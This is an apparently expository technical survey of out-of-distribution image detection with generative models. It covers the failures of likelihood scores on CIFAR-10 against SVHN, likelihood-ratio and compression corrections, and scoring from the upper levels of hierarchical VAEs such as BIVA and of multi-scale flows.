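# Detecting novel images with the upper levels of hierarchical VAEs and multi-scale flows

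## Likelihood scores, hierarchical VAEs and multi-scale flows

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input comes from a different distribution than a model's training data. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of those ten labels to any photograph, often with high confidence, even when the photograph shows something else. A detector that runs first can flag the photograph so that the system can decline to answer or hand the case to a person. Semantic novelty, meaning unfamiliar content such as a new kind of object, is harder and more interesting to detect than unfamiliar texture, contrast or noise.

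Many detectors need class labels for the training images, or examples of novel images to train on. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, object that these requirements build in assumptions about what novel images will look like, which may be wrong for inputs that nobody anticipated. They use only unlabelled training images. The usual tool in that setting is a generative model, which learns a probability distribution over whole images. Two kinds of generative model, hierarchical variational autoencoders (VAEs) and multi-scale flows, arrange their internal variables in levels that run from the pixels upwards, so a detector can score an image using only some of the levels.

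### Likelihood, and how to measure a detector

A trained generative model with parameters $\theta$ assigns every image $x$ a density $p_\theta(x)$. The detection literature calls this the image's likelihood, although strictly a likelihood is a function of the parameters with the data held fixed. Training raises the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$ over the training images, so the obvious detector flags any image whose log-likelihood falls below a threshold. This fails on some well-known pairs of datasets, where the model assigns higher likelihoods to the novel images than to the familiar ones.

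Log-likelihoods of images are large, awkward numbers, so papers usually report bits per dimension. For an image of height $h$, width $w$ and $c$ colour channels, with natural logarithms,

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log p_\theta(x)}{h\,w\,c\,\log 2}.$$

A lower score means a more likely image. The unit comes from data compression. As Kingma and Dhariwal (2018) note in *Glow*, the training objective measures the expected length of an image's encoding. Pixel values are whole numbers, but a flow defines a continuous density, so training adds a little uniform noise to each pixel value to make it continuous.

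CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32×32 pixels with three channels, so it has 3,072 dimensions and takes 24,576 bits to store raw at 8 bits per dimension. The likelihood score from Glow, Kingma and Dhariwal's flow, averages 3.35 bits per dimension, or about 10,300 bits per image. A difference of 0.1 bits per dimension therefore amounts to 307 bits per image, while knowing which of ten equally common classes an image belongs to gives at most 3.3 bits.

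The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random novel image as more novel than a random familiar one. A value of 1 means the detector orders every such pair correctly, 0.5 is chance, and a value well below 0.5 means the score distinguishes the two groups but tends to rate familiar images as more novel. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark suite for this field, treats familiar images as the positives instead of novel ones, which gives the same AUROC when the sign of the score is flipped.

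AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for comparing methods whose scores are on different scales. But it does not determine where to put the threshold, and computing it requires examples of the novel data, which a deployed detector does not have. Havtorn and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives a tolerable rate of false alarms on held-out familiar images.

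### Near and far tests

An AUROC also means little without knowing what the novel images were. Two datasets can differ in content or in low-level statistics, the local properties of an image such as the smoothness and correlation of adjacent pixels. Yang and colleagues therefore separate near-distribution tests, where only the content shifts, from far-distribution tests, where the style or low-level statistics visibly shift as well.

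With CIFAR-10 as the training data, their near tests are CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 classes, and TinyImageNet, from which they removed 1,207 images that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes. Their far tests include handwritten digits, surface textures and photographs of places. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same two near datasets, and its far datasets include SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Much of the work on levels therefore reports its best-known results on a far test, CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

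Papers differ on which novel images count as "near" the training data. Yang and colleagues class FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing) as near to MNIST (handwritten digits) because the two have a similar background style. But a shirt fills far more of the frame than a pen stroke does, and the number of black pixels alone is a good predictor of a model's likelihoods on these two datasets. The pair would therefore not count as near under a test that requires matching low-level statistics. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, *Exploiting Local Flatness* separates near from far by how hard the novel images are to detect.

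*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) suggests how much the choice of test can change the result, though its detectors are neither VAEs nor flows. One of them learns image features without labels and measures an input's distance to its nearest neighbours among those features. Trained on faces, it detects CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.997. On the paper's "adjacent" CIFAR-10 test, where the novel images are closer to the training data, it reaches 0.776, and a baseline that uses labels reaches 0.853. The two tests use different training data, so the comparison is loose, but the drop is far larger than the gaps between methods that researchers usually argue over.

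### One latent layer and the evidence lower bound

A VAE generates an image in two steps. It draws a vector of hidden numbers $z$, the latent variables, from a simple prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian. A neural network called the decoder then turns $z$ into a distribution over images, $p_\theta(x\mid z)$. The likelihood of an image adds up every way in which the model could have produced it:

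$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a realistic decoder, and sampling $z$ blindly from the prior hardly helps, because almost every draw produces some other image. So a VAE has a second network, the encoder, which takes the image and outputs a distribution $q_\phi(z\mid x)$ over the latent values likely to have produced it. Multiplying and dividing by $q_\phi$ inside the integral changes nothing, but it turns the integral into an average over the encoder's guesses:

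$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\right].$$

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;\le\; \log p_\theta(x).$$

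The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log (q/p)$ under $q$, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Here it penalizes the information that the encoder passes through $z$, and the penalty grows as the encoder's distribution for the image moves further from the prior.

The gap between the bound and the truth has an exact form,

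$$\log p_\theta(x) - \mathcal{L}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big),$$

where $p_\theta(z\mid x)$ is the true posterior, the distribution over latents that Bayes' rule would give. For detection this has an awkward consequence. A low ELBO can mean that the image is improbable, or that the encoder handles it badly, and the ELBO alone cannot tell the two apart. Drawing many samples from the encoder and averaging them inside the logarithm tightens the bound, at a price in computation. Maaløe, Fraccaro and colleagues (2019), in *BIVA*, moved from 3.12 to 3.08 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 by going from one sample to 1,000.

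### A hierarchy of latent layers

A hierarchical VAE stacks $L$ layers of latent variables, $z_1$ to $z_L$, with $z_1$ nearest the pixels. Generation runs downwards from the top:

$$p_\theta(x, z_1,\dots,z_L) = p_\theta(x\mid z_1)\,p(z_L)\prod_{i=1}^{L-1} p_\theta(z_i\mid z_{i+1}).$$

The top layer keeps its fixed Gaussian prior. Every other layer has a conditional prior, $p_\theta(z_i\mid z_{i+1})$, typically a Gaussian whose mean and variance a neural network computes from the layer above. The detection scores use these conditional priors because they let the model predict the lower layers from the upper ones without using the image. In deeper models such as NVAE, Very Deep VAE and the model in *Hierarchical VAE with a Diffusion-based VampPrior* (2024), each layer depends on all the layers above it. In BIVA, the pixels also receive input from every layer through skip connections.

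The encoder has to produce values for all the layers, and it can go about this in two directions. Bottom-up inference starts at the pixels and climbs, with each layer computed from the one below:

$$q_\phi(z_1,\dots,z_L\mid x) = q_\phi(z_1\mid x)\prod_{i=2}^{L} q_\phi(z_i\mid z_{i-1}).$$

The top layer then learns about the image only through the samples below it. Top-down inference, which Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues (2016), in *Ladder Variational Autoencoders*, introduced for these models, follows the order of generation instead:

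$$q_\phi(z_1,\dots,z_L\mid x) = q_\phi(z_L\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{L-1} q_\phi(z_i\mid z_{i+1}, x).$$

A first pass runs upward from the image without sampling and computes an estimate at each layer. A second pass then runs downward, and at each layer it merges that estimate with the conditional prior, weighting each by its precision (one over its variance), and samples from the result. For example, if the estimate for one latent variable has mean 2 and variance 1, and the prior given the layer above has mean 0 and variance 1, the two carry equal weight and the merged distribution has mean 1 and variance 0.5. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) notes that later deep models mostly kept the top-down order. BIVA (Bidirectional-Inference VAE) splits the latent variables of each layer below the top into two groups and infers one group bottom-up and the other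 top-down.

With top-down inference the ELBO breaks up neatly by layer:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z_1)\big] - \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z_i\mid z_{i+1},x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z_i\mid z_{i+1})\big)\Big],$$

where the top layer has nothing above it to condition on. Each KL term measures how much the image adds at that layer beyond what the layers above already predicted. In the small example, moving from the prediction (mean 0, variance 1) to the merged distribution (mean 1, variance 0.5) costs 0.86 bits. Had the image suggested 0 as well, the cost would have been 0.14 bits, for the gain in certainty alone. A layer whose term sits at zero for every image contributes nothing about the input, a failure known as posterior collapse.

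The same split is formally valid for bottom-up inference, with terms of the form $\log q_\phi(z_i\mid z_{i-1}) - \log p_\theta(z_i\mid z_{i+1})$ averaged over the encoder's samples. However, only the top term is a true KL divergence. The others compare distributions conditioned on different variables and can in principle be negative, so interpreting them as "information added at this layer" requires some care.

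The layers also differ greatly in size. According to the architecture in their appendix, the smaller model that Havtorn and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has a 16×16 grid with 128 numbers at each position for $z_1$ (32,768 variables), an 8×8 grid with 64 numbers at each position for $z_2$ (4,096 variables), and a vector of 32 numbers for $z_3$. The top layer holds less than a thousandth of the total, and each layer's KL term is a sum over its variables.

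### Flows and the change-of-variables formula

A normalizing flow avoids the bound altogether. It consists of an invertible function $f$ that maps an image to a latent vector $z = f(x)$ of exactly the same size, with a simple density on $z$, usually a standard Gaussian. Since every image corresponds to exactly one $z$, there is no integral to approximate, and the likelihood follows from the change-of-variables formula:

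$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ stretches volume near $x$. In one dimension, for example, $f(x) = 2x$ maps an interval of images to an interval of latents twice as wide. Both intervals have the same probability, so the density at $x$ is twice the Gaussian density at $2x$. An image can therefore have a higher likelihood because the Gaussian density at its latent is high or because the flow stretches volume near the image.

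For a general function of 3,072 variables the determinant would be ruinously expensive. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, build $f$ out of steps that make it cheap. Their coupling layer divides its input into two parts, $a$ and $b$, leaves $a$ alone, and rescales and shifts $b$ by amounts computed from $a$:

$$a' = a, \qquad b' = b \odot \exp\big(s(a)\big) + t(a),$$

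where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Recovering the input is easy, because $a$ is still there to recompute $s(a)$ and $t(a)$. The Jacobian is triangular, so its log-determinant is just the sum of the entries of $s(a)$, and the networks $s$ and $t$ can be as complicated as the designer likes. Successive layers swap roles so that every variable changes eventually, and the log-determinants of the whole stack add up. Glow keeps this design and puts a learned mixing of the channels before each coupling layer.

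### Three scales and 3,072 variables

Passing every variable through every step takes a lot of computation, so Dinh and colleagues set aside half of the remaining variables at regular intervals. Between these points they apply a squeeze, which divides the image into 2×2 blocks and stacks the four pixels of each block as channels. This halves the height and width and quadruples the number of channels without losing any values.

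Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) use a three-scale Glow in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, as Kingma and Dhariwal did for CIFAR-10. A 32×32×3 image goes through it as follows.

| Scale | Shape after the squeeze | Variables that leave here | Variables that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16×16×12 (3,072) | $z_1$: 16×16×6 = 1,536 | 1,536 |
| 2 | 8×8×24 (1,536) | $z_2$: 8×8×12 = 768 | 768 |
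| 3 | 4×4×48 (768) | $z_3$: 4×4×48 = 768 | none |

At each scale the tensor passes through 32 repetitions of the flow's basic step. Half the channels then become latent variables, except at the last scale, where all of them do. The three scales produce 1,536 + 768 + 768 = 3,072 latent variables, the same as the number of input values, because the flow is invertible. The last set, $z_3$, has a grid of only 4×4, but with 48 numbers at each position it has as many variables as a 16×16 colour image, a quarter of the total. The top level of Havtorn and colleagues' VAE has only 32 variables.

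The likelihood divides along the same lines, and *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021) gives the density in general as a product over levels. Writing $h_{i-1}$ for what enters scale $i$ (so $h_0 = x$) and $h_i$ for what goes on from it, Schirrmeister and colleagues define the contribution of each scale as

$$c_i(x) = \log p(z_i) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial (h_i, z_i)}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right|, \qquad \log p(x) = c_1(x) + c_2(x) + c_3(x).$$

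The last scale outputs only $z_3$, with no $h_3$. The determinant at scale 1 covers all 3,072 variables, including those split off at later scales, so $c_1$ is not a score for $z_1$ alone. Many implementations let the prior of $z_1$ depend on the variables passed on to coarser scales. Schirrmeister and colleagues drop that dependence and report no appreciable loss in bits per dimension.

### The hypothesis

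Maaløe and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the higher layers of a deep VAE capture an image's semantics, so a score based on those layers should detect novel content better than the full ELBO. Havtorn and colleagues argue that the lowest latent variables learn generic features that can describe a wide range of images, so a novel image is unusual only at the top of the hierarchy. Schirrmeister and colleagues hold the equivalent view of flows, with local features common to all natural images in the early scales and features more specific to the training data in the last.

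There are reasons to expect the upper levels to represent an image's overall content more than its fine detail. A vector of 32 numbers is too small to hold the exact texture of a photograph, while a 16×16 grid with 128 numbers at each position can hold much more detail. In a flow, the variables that leave at the first scale must become Gaussian early, and Dinh and colleagues argue that they therefore represent more local, fine-grained features. Sønderby and colleagues found that in a five-layer ladder VAE trained on MNIST without labels, the latent values cluster increasingly by digit towards the top.

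However, the training objective doesn't require the upper levels to encode content. Both the ELBO and the exact likelihood depend on the total across levels, however the model distributes information among them, and 768 variables at the end of a flow leave plenty of space for detail. If the upper levels detect novel images better because they encode content, their advantage should persist on near-distribution tests, where only content differs. A higher AUROC on a far test such as SVHN is weaker evidence, because a score that merely handles low-level statistics differently could also produce it.

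## 2018 to 2019: Likelihoods that followed pixel statistics

The obvious way to detect novel images is to set a threshold on log-likelihood, but a model can assign higher likelihoods to novel images than to images like those it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a small version of Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured its likelihoods on SVHN. SVHN's house numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but the model gave them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10's own test images. The same thing happened when they trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. The table gives the averages in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

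| Training data | Familiar test images | Novel test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10: 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST: 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 |

Both gaps exceed one bit per dimension, and histograms of the scores show that the whole novel dataset shifts towards higher likelihoods, not just a few outliers. Nalisnick and colleagues also found the effect with models trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and on ImageNet. Choi, Jang and Alemi independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN failure in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018).

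Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem outside flows, in a VAE and in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts each pixel from the pixels above it and to its left and multiplies the predicted probabilities. Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged.

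However, the simple detector works when the datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN, and a Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST lower likelihoods than MNIST. For both pairs, the plainer dataset gets the higher likelihood, whichever one the model was trained on. The CIFAR-10 model gives the highest likelihood of all to an image of a single flat grey, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

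### Means, variances and smoothness

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent density and a volume term, so Nalisnick and colleagues checked which term raised the likelihood of SVHN images. The latent density is slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be, but the volume term is clearly higher and outweighs that difference. They then trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers only shift values without rescaling them, which makes the volume term the same for every image. SVHN still received higher likelihoods, so the volume term cannot be the whole cause.

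The constant-volume model also simplifies the mathematics. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution, $q$ the novel one, and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$ their covariance matrices. If both have roughly the same mean $x_0$, a second-order expansion of the log-likelihood around that mean gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p_\theta(x_0)\,\big(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*}\big)\Big\}.$$

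A positive value means that the novel data get the higher likelihood. For the constant-volume flow, with the covariances treated as diagonal, the right-hand side becomes

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,\big(V_c^{\,q} - V_c^{\,p^*}\big),$$

where $\sigma_\psi^2$ is the variance of the latent Gaussian, $\alpha_c$ depends on the flow's weights, and $V_c$ is the variance of colour channel $c$ summed over all pixel positions. The three sums are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Every difference is negative and every $\alpha_c^2$ is at least zero. The expression therefore favours SVHN whatever weights the training finds, which fits the failure of the ensemble to help.

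Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance. If so, moving all pixel values towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood because it shrinks the variance, and it did for both datasets.

They call the expansion a crude approximation, and a later experiment suggests that variance is the wrong statistic. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added faint noise to the SVHN images, which raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027. CIFAR-10's variance is 0.06262, so the formula still predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN, but the noisy SVHN images received lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, likewise found that the AUROC for noisy SVHN images quickly approaches 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeds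 about 0.01.

The diagonal approximation leaves out the correlation between adjacent pixels, and this is probably what the noise disturbs. Suppose two adjacent pixels each have a variance of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.999. The difference between them then has a variance of 0.0001. Independent noise that adds 0.00004 to each pixel's variance changes that variance by less than 0.1%, but it raises the variance of the difference by 80%. A model that has learned to expect smooth images would penalize this heavily. The experiment therefore counts against an explanation from pixel variances alone, but not against one from low-level statistics in general. (The architecture of flows adds biases of its own, which researchers examined in 2020.)

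### Thousands of bits against three

Kim and Yoon start from an identity, due to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, that shows how even a well-fitted model can rank the datasets wrongly. With $P$ for the familiar distribution and $Q$ for the novel one,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta) + \mathbb{H}(Q) - \mathbb{H}(P).$$

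The entropy $\mathbb{H}$ is the average number of bits needed to encode an image under a perfect model of its own dataset. A likelihood detector works only if the left-hand side is positive. The first KL term helps because it grows as the distribution of novel images moves further from the model's distribution. But if the novel images are simpler than the training images, $\mathbb{H}(Q) - \mathbb{H}(P)$ is negative and can outweigh that term.

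Nalisnick and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of both effects. An SVHN image takes 2.057 bits per dimension under a Glow trained on SVHN and 2.389 under one trained on CIFAR-10. Over 3,072 dimensions, the unfamiliarity of SVHN therefore adds about 1,020 bits per image. A CIFAR-10 image takes 3.464 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, so an SVHN image is simpler by 1.407 bits per dimension, or about 4,320 bits in total. This difference in complexity is about four times as large as the effect of unfamiliarity, so under the CIFAR-10 model an SVHN image takes about 3,300 fewer bits than a CIFAR-10 image. The estimate treats each Glow as a perfect model of its training data, which it is not.

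Content affects likelihood even less when it is the only thing that differs. A gap of 0.5 bits per dimension, half the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10, amounts to 1,536 bits per image. Identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits, or about 0.001 bits per dimension. A model that captured nothing about which kinds of object exist could make up for it with a tiny improvement in predicting the texture of grass.

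Experiments with class labels support this. In *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016), van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues gave their model the class of each ImageNet image. They calculated that the label, one of a thousand, provides only about 0.003 bits per dimension for a 32×32 image. The log-likelihood barely changed, although the generated images looked much better. *PixelCNN++* (2017), which improved the model, reports that class labels on CIFAR-10 mainly made overfitting harder to avoid.

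In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) trained models that generate images by removing noise step by step, and found that most of an image's code length under these models describes imperceptible detail. *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2022) reports that changing pixel values by at most one level out of 256, which is almost invisible, made the likelihoods of standard models drastically worse.

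The 3.3 bits do not put a ceiling on how strongly a likelihood could react to novel content. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers a probability of practically zero. The trouble is that training hardly rewards this. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes a model that draws from an excellent density $p$ only 1% of the time and from white noise $q$ the other 99%:

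$$\log\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\big] \;\ge\; \log p(x) - \log 100.$$

Nearly everything this model generates is noise, but its log-likelihood falls by at most $\log 100$, which is 4.61 nats or 6.6 bits per image. The log-likelihoods of two CIFAR-10 models can differ by thousands.

The same argument applies to novel images. Suppose a model mixes an excellent density for CIFAR-10 with an excellent one for SVHN in equal parts. Each CIFAR-10 image needs at most one extra bit on top of more than 10,000, so maximising the training likelihood barely favours the pure CIFAR-10 model over the mixture. Yet under the mixture an SVHN image takes only about 6,300 bits. A model can therefore predict familiar images almost as well as possible and still assign a likelihood that barely depends on whether an image's content is familiar.

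### Dividing by a background model

If simplicity adds thousands of bits to the score, a detector could estimate that contribution and remove it. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) came to this idea in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* while trying to recognise DNA from unknown bacteria. They found that the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which gives little information about the species. Similarly, when they trained a PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its proportion of black pixels.

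Ren and colleagues assume that an image consists of a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, generated independently, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. Nobody can say exactly which pixels belong to which part. They therefore train a second model, with parameters $\theta_0$ and the same architecture, on corrupted copies of the training images, in which each pixel has a probability $\mu$ of being replaced by a random value. With the right amount of corruption, the objects become unrecognisable while the general statistics survive. The score is the log of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

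$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S).$$

The approximation holds if both models capture the background equally well, because the background terms then cancel. A low ratio marks an image as novel.

Replacing the likelihood with the ratio raised the AUROC on MNIST from 0.089 to 0.994 when the training data was FashionMNIST, and on SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931 when it was CIFAR-10. Pixel-by-pixel maps for the first pair show that the background contributed most to the likelihood, while the object contributed most to the ratio.

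These are large gains, but the method needs some tuning. Ren and colleagues chose $\mu$, and the strength of a penalty on the background model's weights, by testing on a third dataset of novel images. For FashionMNIST this was NotMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces. Across nine settings the AUROC on NotMNIST ranged from 0.358 to 0.798, so a bad setting can make the detector worse than chance, and even the best setting did much worse on letters than on digits. When they tuned on artificially corrupted training images instead, the AUROC on MNIST was still 0.958.

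Neither image test isolates content, because the familiar and novel images also differ in low-level statistics. The genetic test comes closer, because the familiar and novel bacteria are interleaved on the same family tree. On that test, the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755, and novel classes genetically closer to the training classes tended to be harder to detect.

Ren and colleagues also tried a correction from Choi and colleagues, which takes the average log-likelihood over several separately trained models and subtracts its variance, so that images on which the models disagree score worse. The correction had rejected SVHN in Choi and colleagues' tests with Glow, but with five PixelCNN++ models its AUROC was only 0.146.

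### Subtracting the compressed length

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* that the misleading likelihoods come from the complexity of the whole image, not just its background. In one experiment, they averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single flat colour. The likelihood from a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as the blocks grew, even though none of the images depicted anything.

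They measured complexity with lossless image compressors such as PNG. Let $L(x)$ be the compressed size of an image in bits per dimension. Across a dozen datasets, $L(x)$ had correlations between −0.90 and −0.96 with the log-likelihoods of models trained on CIFAR-10. Used alone to detect SVHN images, compressed size had an AUROC of 0.077, about the same as the 0.083 for the likelihood of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

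Lu and colleagues later showed that the ranking depends little on the training data. They trained Glow on only the image with the lowest likelihood in CIFAR-10's training set. Its ranking of the test images still had a rank correlation of at least 0.84 with that of a Glow trained on the full dataset. The correlation for an untrained Glow was 0.48. PixelCNN++ was an exception, with a correlation of 0.13 after training on the single image.

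Serrà and colleagues' correction subtracts the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p_\theta(x)}{D} - L(x),$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. A high score marks an image as novel, because the model needed more bits than a general-purpose compressor did. A compressor implicitly defines a probability for every image, with shorter files for likelier ones, so $S$ is also a log-likelihood ratio. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) accordingly treats both corrections as the same kind of test, in which the background model or the compressor stands in for the unknown distribution of novel images.

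Here are the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, using a compressor called FLIF.

| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, $S$ | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

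The correction works very well on SVHN, although the result depends on the compressor. With Glow, PNG gives 0.787 and JPEG2000 gives 0.974. The correction helps much less on the near-distribution tests. PixelCNN++ scores barely above chance on CIFAR-100, and the correction makes its result on TinyImageNet worse.

Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 overstates how well it detects novel images, because Serrà and colleagues compared the novel images with CIFAR-10's training images instead of its held-out ones. Held-out CIFAR-10 images are not novel and should score 0.5, but with Glow they score 0.618 (last row of the table). Some of the apparent detection of CIFAR-100 therefore comes from the difference between images the model has trained on and images it hasn't. However, Serrà and colleagues note that CIFAR-100 shares some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so even a perfect detector of novel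 content might not reach 1.

Both corrections rely on a tool outside the trained model to estimate the contribution of pixel detail, either a second network trained on corrupted images or a general-purpose file compressor. Hierarchical VAEs and multi-scale flows already divide their likelihoods among levels, so the levels themselves might be enough to separate the contribution of content from that of pixel statistics.

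## 2019 to 2021: Scoring images from the upper levels of a hierarchical VAE

Maaløe and colleagues built BIVA mainly to bring the likelihoods of VAEs up to those of flows and autoregressive models, but they also used its latent layers to detect novel images. In the ordinary ELBO, the encoder infers every layer from the image, and the lowest layers contribute most to the reconstruction. They instead inferred only the upper layers from the image and generated the lower ones with the model. An image scores well only if its upper layers hold enough information to predict it.

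Scoring images from the upper layers works only if those layers hold some information, and deep VAEs often leave them unused. Maaløe's group trained a 15-layer ladder VAE on CIFAR-10, and it used only its lowest seven layers, while the rest collapsed to their priors. BIVA kept every layer active by using skip connections that give each layer direct input from all the layers above it.

### The upper-level bound

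Pick a level $k$ between 0 and $L-1$, and divide the latent variables into a lower group $z_{\le k}$ and an upper group $z_{>k}$. The likelihood is then

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log\int p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p_\theta(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k})\,p_\theta(z_{>k})\,dz.$$

The derivation follows that of the ELBO, except that only the upper group gets an encoder distribution. Multiplying and dividing by $q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x)$ turns the integral into an average:

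$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k})\,q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x)}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p_\theta(z_{>k})}{q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x)}\right].$$

Moving the logarithm inside the average gives a lower bound, by Jensen's inequality again:

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k})\,q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z) + \log p_\theta(z_{>k}) - \log q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x)\big] \le \log p_\theta(x).$$

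To estimate $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, the encoder first samples the upper latents given the image. The model then samples $z_k$ from its conditional prior given $z_{k+1}$, and so on down to $z_1$, and the decoder computes the likelihood of the pixels given the sampled latents. The formula has no encoder term for the lower latents because they are sampled from the conditional prior. When $k=0$, there are no lower latents, so $\mathcal{L}^{>0}$ is the ordinary ELBO.

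Bottom-up encoders need one adjustment because they compute the upper latents from samples of the lower ones. Havtorn and colleagues pass up the mean of each lower layer instead of a sample, which makes the lower part of the encoder deterministic. The bound still holds because its derivation works for any reasonable distribution over the upper latents.

The distance between the bound and the true log-likelihood is again a KL divergence:

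$$\log p_\theta(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k})\,q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big).$$

This distance is large even for familiar images. For example, the upper latents of a photograph might describe a brown horse on grass. The model may generate convincing grass from them, but the blades will not line up with those in the photograph, and the decoder's likelihood penalizes the mismatch at every pixel.

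### BIVA on house numbers

Maaløe and colleagues trained a 15-layer BIVA on CIFAR-10 and computed the bound for several values of $k$. The table gives the averages in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

| $k$ | Layers inferred from the image | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all 15 | 3.12 | 2.28 |
| 9 | top 6 | 20.93 | 26.76 |
| 11 | top 4 | 35.34 | 58.82 |
| 13 | top 2 | 79.36 | 121.04 |

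The ordinary ELBO ranks the datasets wrongly, as Nalisnick and colleagues had found for other models, but the ranking reverses when the encoder infers only the top six layers. Maaløe's group took this as a sign that BIVA uses high-level semantics to distinguish the two datasets.

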